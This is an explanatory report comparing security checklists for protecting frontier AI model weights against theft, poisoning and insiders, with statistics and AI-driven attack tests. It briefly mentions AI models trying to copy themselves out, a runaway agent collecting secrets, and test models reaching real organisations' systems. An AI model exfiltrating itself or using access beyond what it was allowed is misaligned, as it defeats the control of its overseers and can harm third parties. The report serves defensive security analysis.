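NIST changed the name of its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project to COSIS on 20 October 2026, because an executive order had told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The subject matter is the same, and earlier documents keep their old titles.

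The overlay for developers would matter most for protecting weights. In it, NIST plans to link the controls in its catalogue to two existing documents, a guide to secure software development for generative AI and draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. NIST has not published this overlay, and the others are late too. It aimed to release a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, then moved the target to between April and June 2026. The project page, last updated on 20 October, still lists only a concept paper and an outline. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

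The best guide to what the overlays will contain is the annotated outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. It covers predictive AI and uses two examples, forecasting when machines will need maintenance and screening job applicants. NIST assumed that organisations would already have the agency's moderate baseline in place, and asked reviewers whether this was the right starting point. The moderate baseline is too low for a developer of leading models, because model weights need the high baseline.

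NIST chooses controls by matching each attack in its taxonomy of machine learning attacks to controls in the catalogue, and it notes which of these the moderate baseline already includes. The outline works through 11 controls as examples. Five are in the moderate baseline, so the overlay only explains how to apply them to AI. Least privilege, for instance, has to cover training pipelines and AI agents as well as people. NIST suggests giving each pipeline its own identity, with access only to particular datasets, model files and computers. Such limits would reduce the number of secrets a runaway agent like OpenAI's could collect.

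The other six controls go beyond the moderate baseline. The most relevant to weights is "Prevent Exfiltration", which requires an organisation to prevent unauthorised copying of data out of its systems and to test whether its protections work. NIST's outline applies this control only once a model is in use, on the assumption that theft may do less harm during training and that ordinary IT methods may prevent it. That is reasonable for a company that predicts machine failures. But the late checkpoints of a leading model are worth nearly as much as the finished product, so the developers' overlay will need a different assumption.

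Another of the six, "Detect Unauthorized Commands", would have software check incoming data for hidden system commands. The intruder at Hugging Face got in through a dataset that ran code, so this control addresses a kind of attack that has already happened.

### Broad lists for any company that uses AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance for cloud computing, has a much longer list that companies can already use. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) introduces the latest version, which maps its controls to the EU's AI Act and other AI standards. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 in the first version. The Model Security domain has 13 controls for threats such as poisoning.

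Many of the other controls come from the Alliance's existing matrix for cloud services. Encryption and key management have 21 controls, more than Model Security. A company that runs ordinary cloud security well would meet a large part of the AI matrix before doing anything specific to AI.

Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, a comparison by an outside group, estimates how much of each control NIST's catalogue already addresses. The estimates average 74.4% across the 243 controls in that version, and 198 of them (81%) are at least 65%. These are rough judgements, and some of the comments do not match the controls they accompany. The comment on "AI Cache Protection", for example, concerns the origin of models. The comparison also uses NIST's whole catalogue, whereas most organisations adopt only a baseline drawn from it. Prevent Exfiltration, for example, counts towards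 the 74.4% if a mapping cites it, although the moderate baseline does not include it.

The matrix is most useful as an index. ReversingLabs, a security company, notes that the matrix links its controls to nine categories of AI threat, including data poisoning. A developer worried about one category can find the relevant controls without reading all 247.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI also known as EN 304 223, sets out 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. It grew out of the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European version, 20 months after the UK code appeared.

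The standard helps most with poisoned data. Developers must check and clean their training data and document where any public data came from and how they obtained it. The record should include at least each page's URL and the date and time of collection. ETSI reasons that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all, so they need a way to check whether a reported attack reached their data. The time of collection helps against frontrunning. If an attacker's edit to Wikipedia lasted ten minutes on a known day, a developer who collected the page a week later can ignore it. These records do not prevent poisoning, and a developer who finds poisoned data may still have to retrain the model.

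The standard also requires a full inventory of AI assets, which would help find forgotten checkpoints. Developers must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. Hu and colleagues recommended the same limit as a defense against backdoored agents.

It is much weaker on theft. Only one provision mentions model weights, compared with five on staff training and awareness. That provision requires "proportionate protections" where weights could be confidential, which a developer could reasonably read as anything from a password to an isolated network.

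ETSI's standards require a company that runs an AI system to log what users and the system do ("shall"), but only recommend that it analyse the logs ("should"). Log analysis was the missing step in Linwei Ding's case at Google.

### What the EU code requires for weights

The EU's code of practice is much more specific about weights, but applies to far fewer companies. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who drafted the code's safety and security chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties, but worried that the threshold would soon cover many more.

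The code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

Each developer that signs the code sets itself a security goal. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that developers must name the attackers their measures are meant to stop. It also describes several measures for weights that the developer has not made public:

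- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights
- prevent unauthorised copying to devices that the developer does not manage
- protect the weights in transit and in storage, including temporary storage
- let only the staff who need it into data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and regularly inspect these sites for unauthorised people or devices.

Cyber Essentials requires none of these. The register addresses the problem behind Uber's loss of user data. The inspections would cover a device like the recorder OpenAI's staff found in a conference room, if the developer counted that room as sensitive.

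*GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a summary by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, adds that security measures include protection against insiders. It lists cleaning the training data and staging customers' access to a model as possible safety measures, but developers can choose others. *Safety Security Framework*, an example of the policy developers have to write, sets RAND's SL3 as the minimum security goal and includes encryption of the weights. A developer that met this goal would be well ahead of ordinary baselines.

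The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that the model was involved. They must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Developers can no longer choose whether to tell regulators about a theft, but the five days do not start until someone notices it.

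### Controls against the most capable states

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit formed in March 2025, wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In 2024, RAND considered that level out of reach. The task force assumes an attack by a state with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in March 2026 and contains 43 controls from ten families in NIST's catalogue. The drafters consulted security staff from leading AI companies, but say that naming someone in the acknowledgements does not imply endorsement. They chose measures that take years to arrange, such as special buildings and new chip designs, and left out most ordinary controls, which they expect developers to take from existing high-security baselines. A developer could therefore meet all 43 controls, including those on building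 shielding, without patching its software.

The standard's central idea is the weight enclave, an isolated area inside a network that has no outside connections. Everything that needs the weights runs there, including training. Only tested and signed programs may run in the enclave, so the standard bans interactive coding there. Researchers can run untested experiments on confined machines outside it, without direct access to the weights.

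Each developer sets its own hardware limit on data leaving the enclave, and the drafters list the right threshold as an open question. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives. The drafters also acknowledge that training a single model across several sites may become impossible, because each enclave has to be in one building.

Other controls depend on suppliers. The standard requires AI chips that can block their host computer from reading their memory, so that an attacker who controls the host cannot read the weights. The drafters write that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips this protection relies on the main processor. They also write that chipmakers need to hear such requirements before they finish a design. A developer that waited for a serious threat before asking for a feature would be several years too late.

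To prevent data poisoning, developers must hold all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags. If a developer collected a billion documents and the software flagged 0.1% of them, reviewers would have a million to read. At one minute each, that would take about eight people a year, though the standard allows them to check a sample. The drafters concede that even the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so the screening would mainly stop careless ones.

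To guard against insider threats, the standard divides jobs into five sensitivity levels, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each higher level. At least two authorised people must always be present in the most secure areas, and two people must approve operations on the weights. Companies must rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Ding's main series of uploads lasted almost a year, so it could have fallen entirely between two screenings. In that case, detection would have depended on the continuous monitoring that the standard also requires. The drafters doubt that private companies can vet people well enough against state recruitment without government help.

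They also describe a distinct kind of insider, AI models that try to copy themselves out, but this version has no controls specific to such models.

### Which attacks each list addresses

The table compares the lists with Cyber Essentials. "Covered" means a list requires a measure aimed at the attack, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. "Partly" means a more general measure would hinder the attack, or the specific measure is optional or addresses only a small part of the problem. The entries for NIST come from its January outline and could change.

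| List | Weight theft | Distillation | Data poisoning | Malicious model files | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Partly: MFA, patching | Absent | Absent | Partly: malware protection | Partly: user access control |
| NIST outline | Partly: Prevent Exfiltration, SC-7(10) | Partly: System Monitoring, SI-4(2) | Covered: System Monitoring, SI-4(2) | Partly: Detect Unauthorized Commands, SI-3(8) | Partly: Least Privilege, AC-6 |
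| AI Controls Matrix | Partly: Data Encryption, CEK-03 | Partly: API Security, AIS-10 | Covered: Model Security domain | Covered: Model Security domain | Partly: Identity and Access Management domain |
| ETSI | Partly: "proportionate protections", 5.2.1-4.2 | Partly: limits on customer access, 5.2.2-2 | Covered: data checks, 5.2.1-4.1; source records, 5.2.4-2 | Partly: published hashes, 5.2.4-1.2 | Partly: least privilege, 5.2.2-3 |
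| EU code | Covered: register of copies, limits on copying | Partly: staged access (optional) | Partly: data cleaning (optional) | Partly: software updates | Covered: insider protections |
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Covered: Prevent Exfiltration, SC-7(10) | Covered: no outside connections, SC-7 | Covered: data screening, AC-4(15) | Covered: Authorized Software, CM-7(5) | Covered: Personnel Screening, PS-3; Dual Authorization, AC-3(2) |

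These checklists are weakest against distillation. The SL5 Standard prevents it only by keeping outsiders from reaching the model, so a developer could not sell access to a model protected this way. The other lists rely on measures such as monitoring and rate limits, which distillers already evade.

The lack of protection against malicious model files is easier to fix. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they share, which lets users detect later tampering but not malicious code that the original publisher included. Banning file formats that can store code would protect users better.

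We cannot tell from the marks whether any of these lists reduces incidents. Neither ETSI nor the SL5 Task Force supports its requirements with figures on incidents among organisations that meet them, and there has been little time to collect any. ETSI's standard is a year old, the SL5 Standard is a first draft, and NIST's overlays are not out. Cyber Essentials had existed for about eight years before the government published its first comparison of insurance claims. For now, the case for the AI lists rests on expert judgement and reasoning about how attacks work. That case is fairly strong for limiting outgoing data, because the minimum time needed to copy out a model's weights can be calculated from their size and the limit. It is weak for screening training text for poisoned data.

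### Whether to prescribe controls

Supporters of detailed lists want to compare companies. An auditor can search a randomly chosen server for copies of the weights and check whether they appear in the register that the EU code requires. Nobody can audit "proportionate protections" in the same way, because two developers with very different security could both claim to have them. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), the assessment and audit material that accompanies the matrix is more important than the extra controls.

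Common rules may also make it easier for developers to adopt security measures that would slow research, such as weight enclaves. A developer that built enclaves alone could fall behind its competitors. If the rules required enclaves, developers would not lose ground to others under the same rules, but companies outside them would still gain an advantage. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggests that the EU code may shape expectations of leading developers worldwide, which would reduce that advantage.

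Even a detailed checklist leaves a lot open to interpretation. NIST's outline and the SL5 Standard both include a control called Prevent Exfiltration, with the same wording from the same catalogue. In the outline, it means testing whether people can extract information from a model by using it. In the SL5 Standard, it means physically limiting how much data can leave the building. Two companies could both report having this control when only one would be hard to steal weights from. A useful checklist has to specify how strong each control must be, as well as name it.

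Lists also go out of date. NIST built its overlay method on a taxonomy of attacks that it published in March 2025. In November 2026, before any overlay had appeared, NIST (2026) released a new draft of the taxonomy that focuses on attacks on AI agents. In June 2026, NIST (2026) had announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. Even if no fixed set of defences can be complete, an incomplete set can stop many attacks, so the proof is a better argument for revising lists often than for doing without them.

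The other common objection is that compliance takes attention away from a company's own risks. RAND gives this warning about its own security levels, and similar doubts about compulsory measures appear in the review that compared single controls in ordinary IT. The burden depends partly on a company's size. If documenting each control took two working days a year, the 247 controls in the AI Controls Matrix would take 494 days, or a little over two full-time jobs. A leading developer could easily absorb that work, but it would leave a start-up's only security engineer no time for anything else.

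The quality of the audit matters more to a large developer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* first tell auditors to confirm that policies for model assurance exist and are version-controlled. They also ask auditors to use professional judgement, but a busy auditor can easily review only the paperwork, and a developer could pass that review while keeping its checkpoints on an unprotected server.

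The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* tries to combine the two approaches. A developer names the attackers it must withstand and may use newer methods than the usual ones if it records why it chose them. This suits companies that know more about their systems than regulators do. It works less well if a developer names only weak attackers and the regulator is unwilling to challenge the choice.

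The strongest candidates for fixed rules are measures that work however an attacker gets in, such as a register of copies, a cap on outgoing data and a ban on unsigned code near the weights. Because thieves can compress weights, a rule should set the data cap as a share of the smallest usable copy.

A fixed checklist item is poorly suited to detecting poisoned data, because attackers can change their methods once they learn what a detector looks for. The SL5 Standard instead requires developers to record which version of the detector screened each batch of data, so that they can screen it again when a better one becomes available.

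## Testing protection when thefts are rare

The best way to test whether a checklist protects model weights would be to compare thefts at developers that follow it with thefts at similar developers that don't. But there are too few leading developers, and too few known thefts, for this comparison to give a clear answer within a useful time. The remaining options are expert judgement, outside reviews of developers' security, and staged attacks. Staged attacks are the most promising because researchers can repeat them.

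### How many thefts a comparison needs

Suppose that developers without a checklist have a 5% chance per year of losing their weights, and that the checklist halves this to 2.5%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power, and treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. The number of developer-years they need in each group (one developer observed for one year is one developer-year) is then

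n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly theft rates without and with the checklist, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 5% and 2.5%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0719 / 0.000625, or about 900 developer-years in each group.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice was drafted with the expectation that its strictest duties would cover 5 to 15 companies. Fifteen developers, divided about evenly between the two groups, would need 120 years to accumulate the 1,800 developer-years. The table repeats the calculation for other theft rates, always assuming that the checklist halves the rate.

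| Yearly theft rate without the checklist | Developer-years needed in each group | Time needed with 15 developers | Thefts expected in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 26 years | 59 |
| 10% | 430 | 58 years | 65 |
| 5% | 900 | 120 years | 68 |
| 2% | 2,300 | 310 years | 69 |

Researchers need to see roughly 60 to 70 thefts to show that a checklist halves the theft rate, whatever that rate is, so the last column hardly changes. A more effective checklist, such as one that cut the annual rate from 5% to 0.5%, could be tested with about 200 developer-years in each group and 11 thefts, but 15 developers would still need 27 years to provide that much data.

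Even these figures are optimistic. They depend on the two groups being otherwise alike, which is unlikely because the developers that attract the most capable attackers have the most reason to adopt a checklist. They also depend on the theft rate staying the same for decades, while attackers' tools have changed a great deal in 2026 alone.

We can't learn much from a record with no thefts either. Observing ten developers for three years gives 30 developer-years. If the yearly theft rate is p, the chance of seeing no thefts is (1 − p) to the power of 30, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. Seeing no thefts is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with any rate up to nearly 10% a year. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of observations, here 3/30.

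The same record would occur 21% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and 47% of the time if it were 2.5%. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely beforehand should now assign a probability of about 69% to the lower one. That is some reason for optimism about developers' security, but without a comparison group it doesn't show that any particular checklist helped.

The upper bound also depends on what counts as a theft. The two known leaks, of models from Meta and Mistral, came from people who had received the files legitimately. If both counted as thefts and fell within those 30 developer-years, the bound would rise from about 10% to about 20% a year.

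### Thefts that nobody notices

All these calculations assume that developers notice every theft and that the public hears about it. If developers notice only half, the upper bound from a clean record doubles to about 20% a year, and if they notice one in five, it rises to about 50%. With half of thefts unnoticed, the recorded rates in the main example would also fall to 2.5% and 1.25%, and researchers would need more data to compare the groups, about 1,840 developer-years in each.

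More data would not help if the checklist changes how many thefts developers notice. Suppose a checklist halves the annual theft rate from 5% to 2.5%, while its monitoring rules double the share of thefts that developers notice from 30% to 60%. Developers with and without the checklist would then both record thefts at 1.5% a year, and the checklist would appear to have no effect.

The bias can also go the other way. Suppose that crude criminals, whom developers always notice, steal weights at 1% a year, and that intelligence services, whom developers never notice, steal them at 4%. A checklist that stopped every criminal and no intelligence service would reduce recorded thefts by 100% and actual thefts by 20%. The simplest baselines are probably closer to this second case, because they aim at common attacks and don't require anyone to look for an intruder.

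### How RAND scored what attackers can do

RAND's 2024 study of model weights used expert judgement because data were lacking. RAND interviewed 32 experts and drew on the interviews to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 attack vectors would be for each of five groups of attackers.

Many of the experts RAND interviewed knew of secret state operations, so their judgement may reflect thefts that no public count of breaches would include. But they usually can't describe those operations, so outsiders can't check whether the experts are interpreting them correctly.

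The scores are also hard to turn into an estimate of risk. A 4 means a vector is more feasible than a 2, but not that it is twice as likely to succeed. The scores don't measure how often attackers try, and they give little indication of how far a given control would lower attackers' chances. A single number can hide disagreement. If half the experts would give a vector a 1 and the other half a 5, the average is 3, the same as if all of them thought it moderately feasible.

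Such disagreements did come up, mostly over measures against state attacks, on which there is hardly any other evidence. The experts largely agreed on measures against ordinary criminals, on whom insurers already have plenty of data.

Researchers could make such judgements easier to test by asking each expert for a probability, such as the chance that a specified kind of team would copy a developer's weights within a year, and publishing the full range of answers. They could also ask the same experts to predict the results of staged attacks, and give more weight to those who predict well.

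### Reviews that put two developers near SL3

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies are at or just below SL3, the level for stopping criminal syndicates but not leading state-backed groups. Reuters said it could not verify the report and that neither company immediately answered its request for comment, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

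Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Her assessment is slightly harsher than the anonymous one, according to which either company may have reached that level.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the newspaper's characterisation of the reviews, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to the company's internal systems. The article includes no comment from OpenAI, which did not respond to Reuters.

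Anthropic's objection is serious. Outside reviewers may rate a company too low because they can't see an unannounced limit on outgoing data, or too high because they can't see a forgotten checkpoint on shared storage. Anthropic has not said which of RAND's findings are mistaken.

Anthropic's own statements are better evidence than the anonymous ones, because it had little to gain from making them. Faisal reports that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 as inadequate. In the same report, Anthropic treated sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-day flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer meets the necessary standard, and that it is investing heavily to reach it. These statements fit a rating around SL3, although Anthropic was not grading itself on RAND's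 scale.

If the rating is roughly right, both companies are well beyond an ordinary baseline, since SL1 and SL2 consist largely of familiar controls applied more thoroughly. A Cyber Essentials certificate would then do little for either of them. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen recommends different kinds of improvements, namely isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can reach. Mehta notes that these could slow the development of new models. Rosen also thinks developers would benefit from classified threat assessments, which only a government can supply.

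Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the companies should have to do much more. She said their spending on security did not match how they describe the risks of AI. Her criticism may be fair, but spending would be a poor measure of protection, because a firm can spend heavily on security products and still leave one copy of the weights exposed.

A more basic limit of reviews like these is that they can't show whether a checklist's measures work. A reviewer records which measures a developer has in place, but the claim that those measures stop a certain kind of attacker rests on the judgment of RAND's experts, so a rating of SL3 can't confirm that SL3 measures work. Reviews are also hard to learn from when everyone gets a similar result. According to an earlier report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage,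 Report Says*, today's top AI data centres are vulnerable to both theft and sabotage, and those under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, probably have the same weaknesses. If every site fails, nobody can tell whether a given control helps by comparing sites with and without it.

A published list of the measures a developer lacks would be more useful than a single rating, since "just below SL3" could mean one missing approval rule or an unprotected copy of the weights, but the list would also help attackers. As a reasonable compromise, reviewers with full internal access could give the details to a regulator and publish only the rating, the date and the number of gaps. On the day of the Financial Times report, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. He was talking about assessing models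 and safety measures, but a review of weight security needs the same kind of access.

### Staged attacks by AI models

Testers who stage an attack, as CISA's red teams do, don't have to wait for a real thief, and they know about every attempt, including the failures. A cyber range provides a simulated network where testers can run the same attack many times without endangering anyone.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports such a test on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, which makes it a fair stand-in for an AI developer's office systems. The institute designed it with NCSC, spent five months building it, and hardened it according to good security practice. Unlike many ranges, it has no deliberately planted weaknesses.

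Three OpenAI models attacked it. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the loss of its twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, and its median run cost $168.

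The model succeeded in all 12 runs. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, applied in reverse, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so if its true success rate were below 78%. The remaining range, 78% to 100%, is wider than the 0% to 10% range for real attackers, which is based on 30 developer-years without a theft. But the testers know that the model tried 12 times, while nobody knows how many thieves tried during those 30 developer-years.

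The experts also overestimated how well the range would resist the next models. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The people who built it made this mistake despite knowing the network better than any outside reviewer could. This is a single case, but it is a reason to be cautious about expert scores that predate these models, including RAND's from 2024.

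### What the test conditions change

The test differed from a real attack in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out clearly, and most of them made the models' task easier:

- **No defenders.** Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms.
- **A head start.** A setup error gave the models more access at the beginning than the institute had intended.
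- **No safeguards.** The institute switched off the protections that normally make the models refuse to carry out cyberattacks.

The absence of defenders probably matters most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside evaluation of the model, found that it succeeded in 100% of network attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% of challenges on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. But it succeeded in only 52% of challenges on evading detection, up from 51%. A developer with a good monitoring team might therefore have caught many of the intrusions that succeeded on the range.

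Cyber Essentials does not require such monitoring, so in that respect an undefended range realistically models an organisation that has only the certificate. The results suggest that this omission matters more now than it did when the scheme began.

Starting the attacker with some access limits what the test can show about baselines, because controls such as patching and MFA mainly protect against initial entry, and this attacker has already passed part of that stage. The test is closer to a case in which someone has stolen a researcher's login, which a large developer should expect to happen eventually.

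The result is still relevant to a well-resourced attacker even though the safeguards were switched off, because someone who had stolen a model's weights could train away its refusals and use it to attack other developers. An ordinary customer would find this harder, and Thesis9 rightly points out that the test does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict the result on Zero Energy. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations mean different things by "hardened". The institute's network followed good practice but still had to work as a company's network, with users, servers and connections between them, whereas a fully hardened target may have almost nothing left to attack. If so, the two results support the case for storing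 weights on isolated machines that do very little else.

Finally, a simulated network contains only what its builders put in it, so it probably understates the weaknesses of real companies. Those have old servers, security exceptions and forgotten copies of files, like the 38 terabytes that Microsoft exposed by accident. A simulation also doesn't test the physical limits on theft. An attacker who breaks into a network still has to move a terabyte out of it, and a hardware cap on outgoing data works the same way against an AI attacker as against a human one.

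### Evidence gathered against human attackers

Most of the evidence for baseline controls comes from the years before AI models could do this. Marsh McLennan's comparison of individual controls uses incidents from 2020 and 2021, and the Israeli survey covers about the same period. The attackers in those data were people with limited time, and many moved on when a target was difficult.

AI can make repeated theft attempts much cheaper. In the earlier hypothetical example of independent attempts, a baseline reduces each attempt's chance of stealing the weights from about 11% to 4.5%. If a skilled human team costs $100,000 per attempt, the baseline raises the expected cost of a successful theft from about $890,000 to $2.2 million, which might deter a criminal group. If an AI attempt costs $168, the baseline raises the expected cost from about $1,500 to $3,700. The percentage increase is about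 the same, but $3,700 is unlikely to deter anyone who wants the weights.

A defence can lose its value quickly. The controls on Zero Energy completely stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but did not stop its successors. Any measured benefit of a checklist therefore needs a date and a description of the attacker, and a figure such as 92% fewer insurance claims may not hold the next year. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to reassess their resilience.

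Attackers may already be using such tools. The New York Times reported on 4 December, citing US officials, that hackers tied to China are suspected of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to breach networks at several US agencies, including sensitive ones at the CIA and FBI. The Jerusalem Post says Artex can automate attacks and hit many organisations in quick succession. Reuters could not verify this report either, and China has historically denied such accusations. Both agencies work under government baselines far longer than Cyber Essentials, so the breaches, if confirmed, would show that a long checklist does not guarantee safety, but not how many other attacks it had stopped.

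### A controlled test of a checklist

Researchers could test the checklist itself by building the same network twice on a range, once with a baseline's controls and once without, and having the same model attack both. If the model succeeded in 80% of runs without the controls and 40% with them, about 20 runs on each network would be enough to detect the difference, by the earlier formula. At $168 a run, the 40 attacks would cost less than $7,000 in computing, although building the network would cost far more. There would be no selection effects, because the researchers would decide which network has the controls.

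The AI Security Institute's results are not such a test, because Zero Energy differs from the institute's earlier range in much more than its controls. The earlier range, which Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete in April, was small and weakly defended. If a model beats both versions of a network every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra might, researchers would also have to compare how long it takes or how many alarms it sets off. Those measures would be useful because a developer with a monitoring team benefits from every hour of delay.

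Testers could also add controls one at a time, which would avoid the main problem with insurers' rankings, that careful firms adopt many controls at once. The most informative test would compare the same network with and without people watching it, to show how much of an AI attacker's advantage disappears once somebody can respond.

 That comparison would show how much of an AI attacker's advantage disappears once somebody can respond.

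### Which data exist and which are missing

Incident reports would be the most direct source of evidence, and some reporting duties already exist. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must tell regulators about stolen weights within five days of learning of the theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state agency. As enacted, it counts the theft of weights only if death or injury results, so a foreign state could steal a developer's best model without triggering that provision. The law provides for yearly anonymised summaries from 2027. A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

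These duties will help with thefts that developers notice, but no public count of reports about model weights appears to exist yet. None of the duties requires a developer to record which controls were working at the time of a theft. Researchers would need that record to connect the theft with a gap in a checklist.

Developers also disclose some incidents voluntarily. *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes one such disclosure, which came days after OpenAI reported a similar incident. In both cases the intrusion came from the developer's own models. A company whose weights had been stolen would have stronger reasons to keep quiet, so voluntary disclosures are a poor basis for estimating how often thefts occur.

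Regulators could learn more by also collecting reports of near misses, such as an intruder who reached the internal network but not the weights. If 40% of developers without a checklist and 20% of those with one had a near miss each year, researchers would need about 80 developer-years in each group to detect the difference. With 15 developers in total, that would still take about 11 years. Near misses are also a good substitute for thefts only if the attackers who cause them resemble the ones who succeed.

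Insurers hold detailed records on ordinary firms, but none appears to have published claims data for AI developers as a group. Such data would mostly cover ransomware and fraud. Cyber policies commonly exclude the value of stolen trade secrets, so a developer whose weights were stolen might have no claim to make. The records could still show whether basic controls protect the thousands of smaller AI companies from the attacks that all firms face.

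Published attack tests are the fastest-growing source of evidence, but they depend on developers' cooperation. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the AI Security Institute would not get access to new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. The institute has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra and expects to test other developers' models.

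Most of these tests measure how well models attack, but judging checklists requires measuring how well developers defend. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes an exception, in which someone used Anthropic's model to break into OpenAI's product as part of a bug-hunting programme. Such programmes find real flaws, but they usually reveal only the successful attacks. To estimate a developer's protection, outsiders would also need to know how many attempts failed, how far each one got and which controls stopped it. No leading developer appears to have published these details for an attack exercise on its own network.
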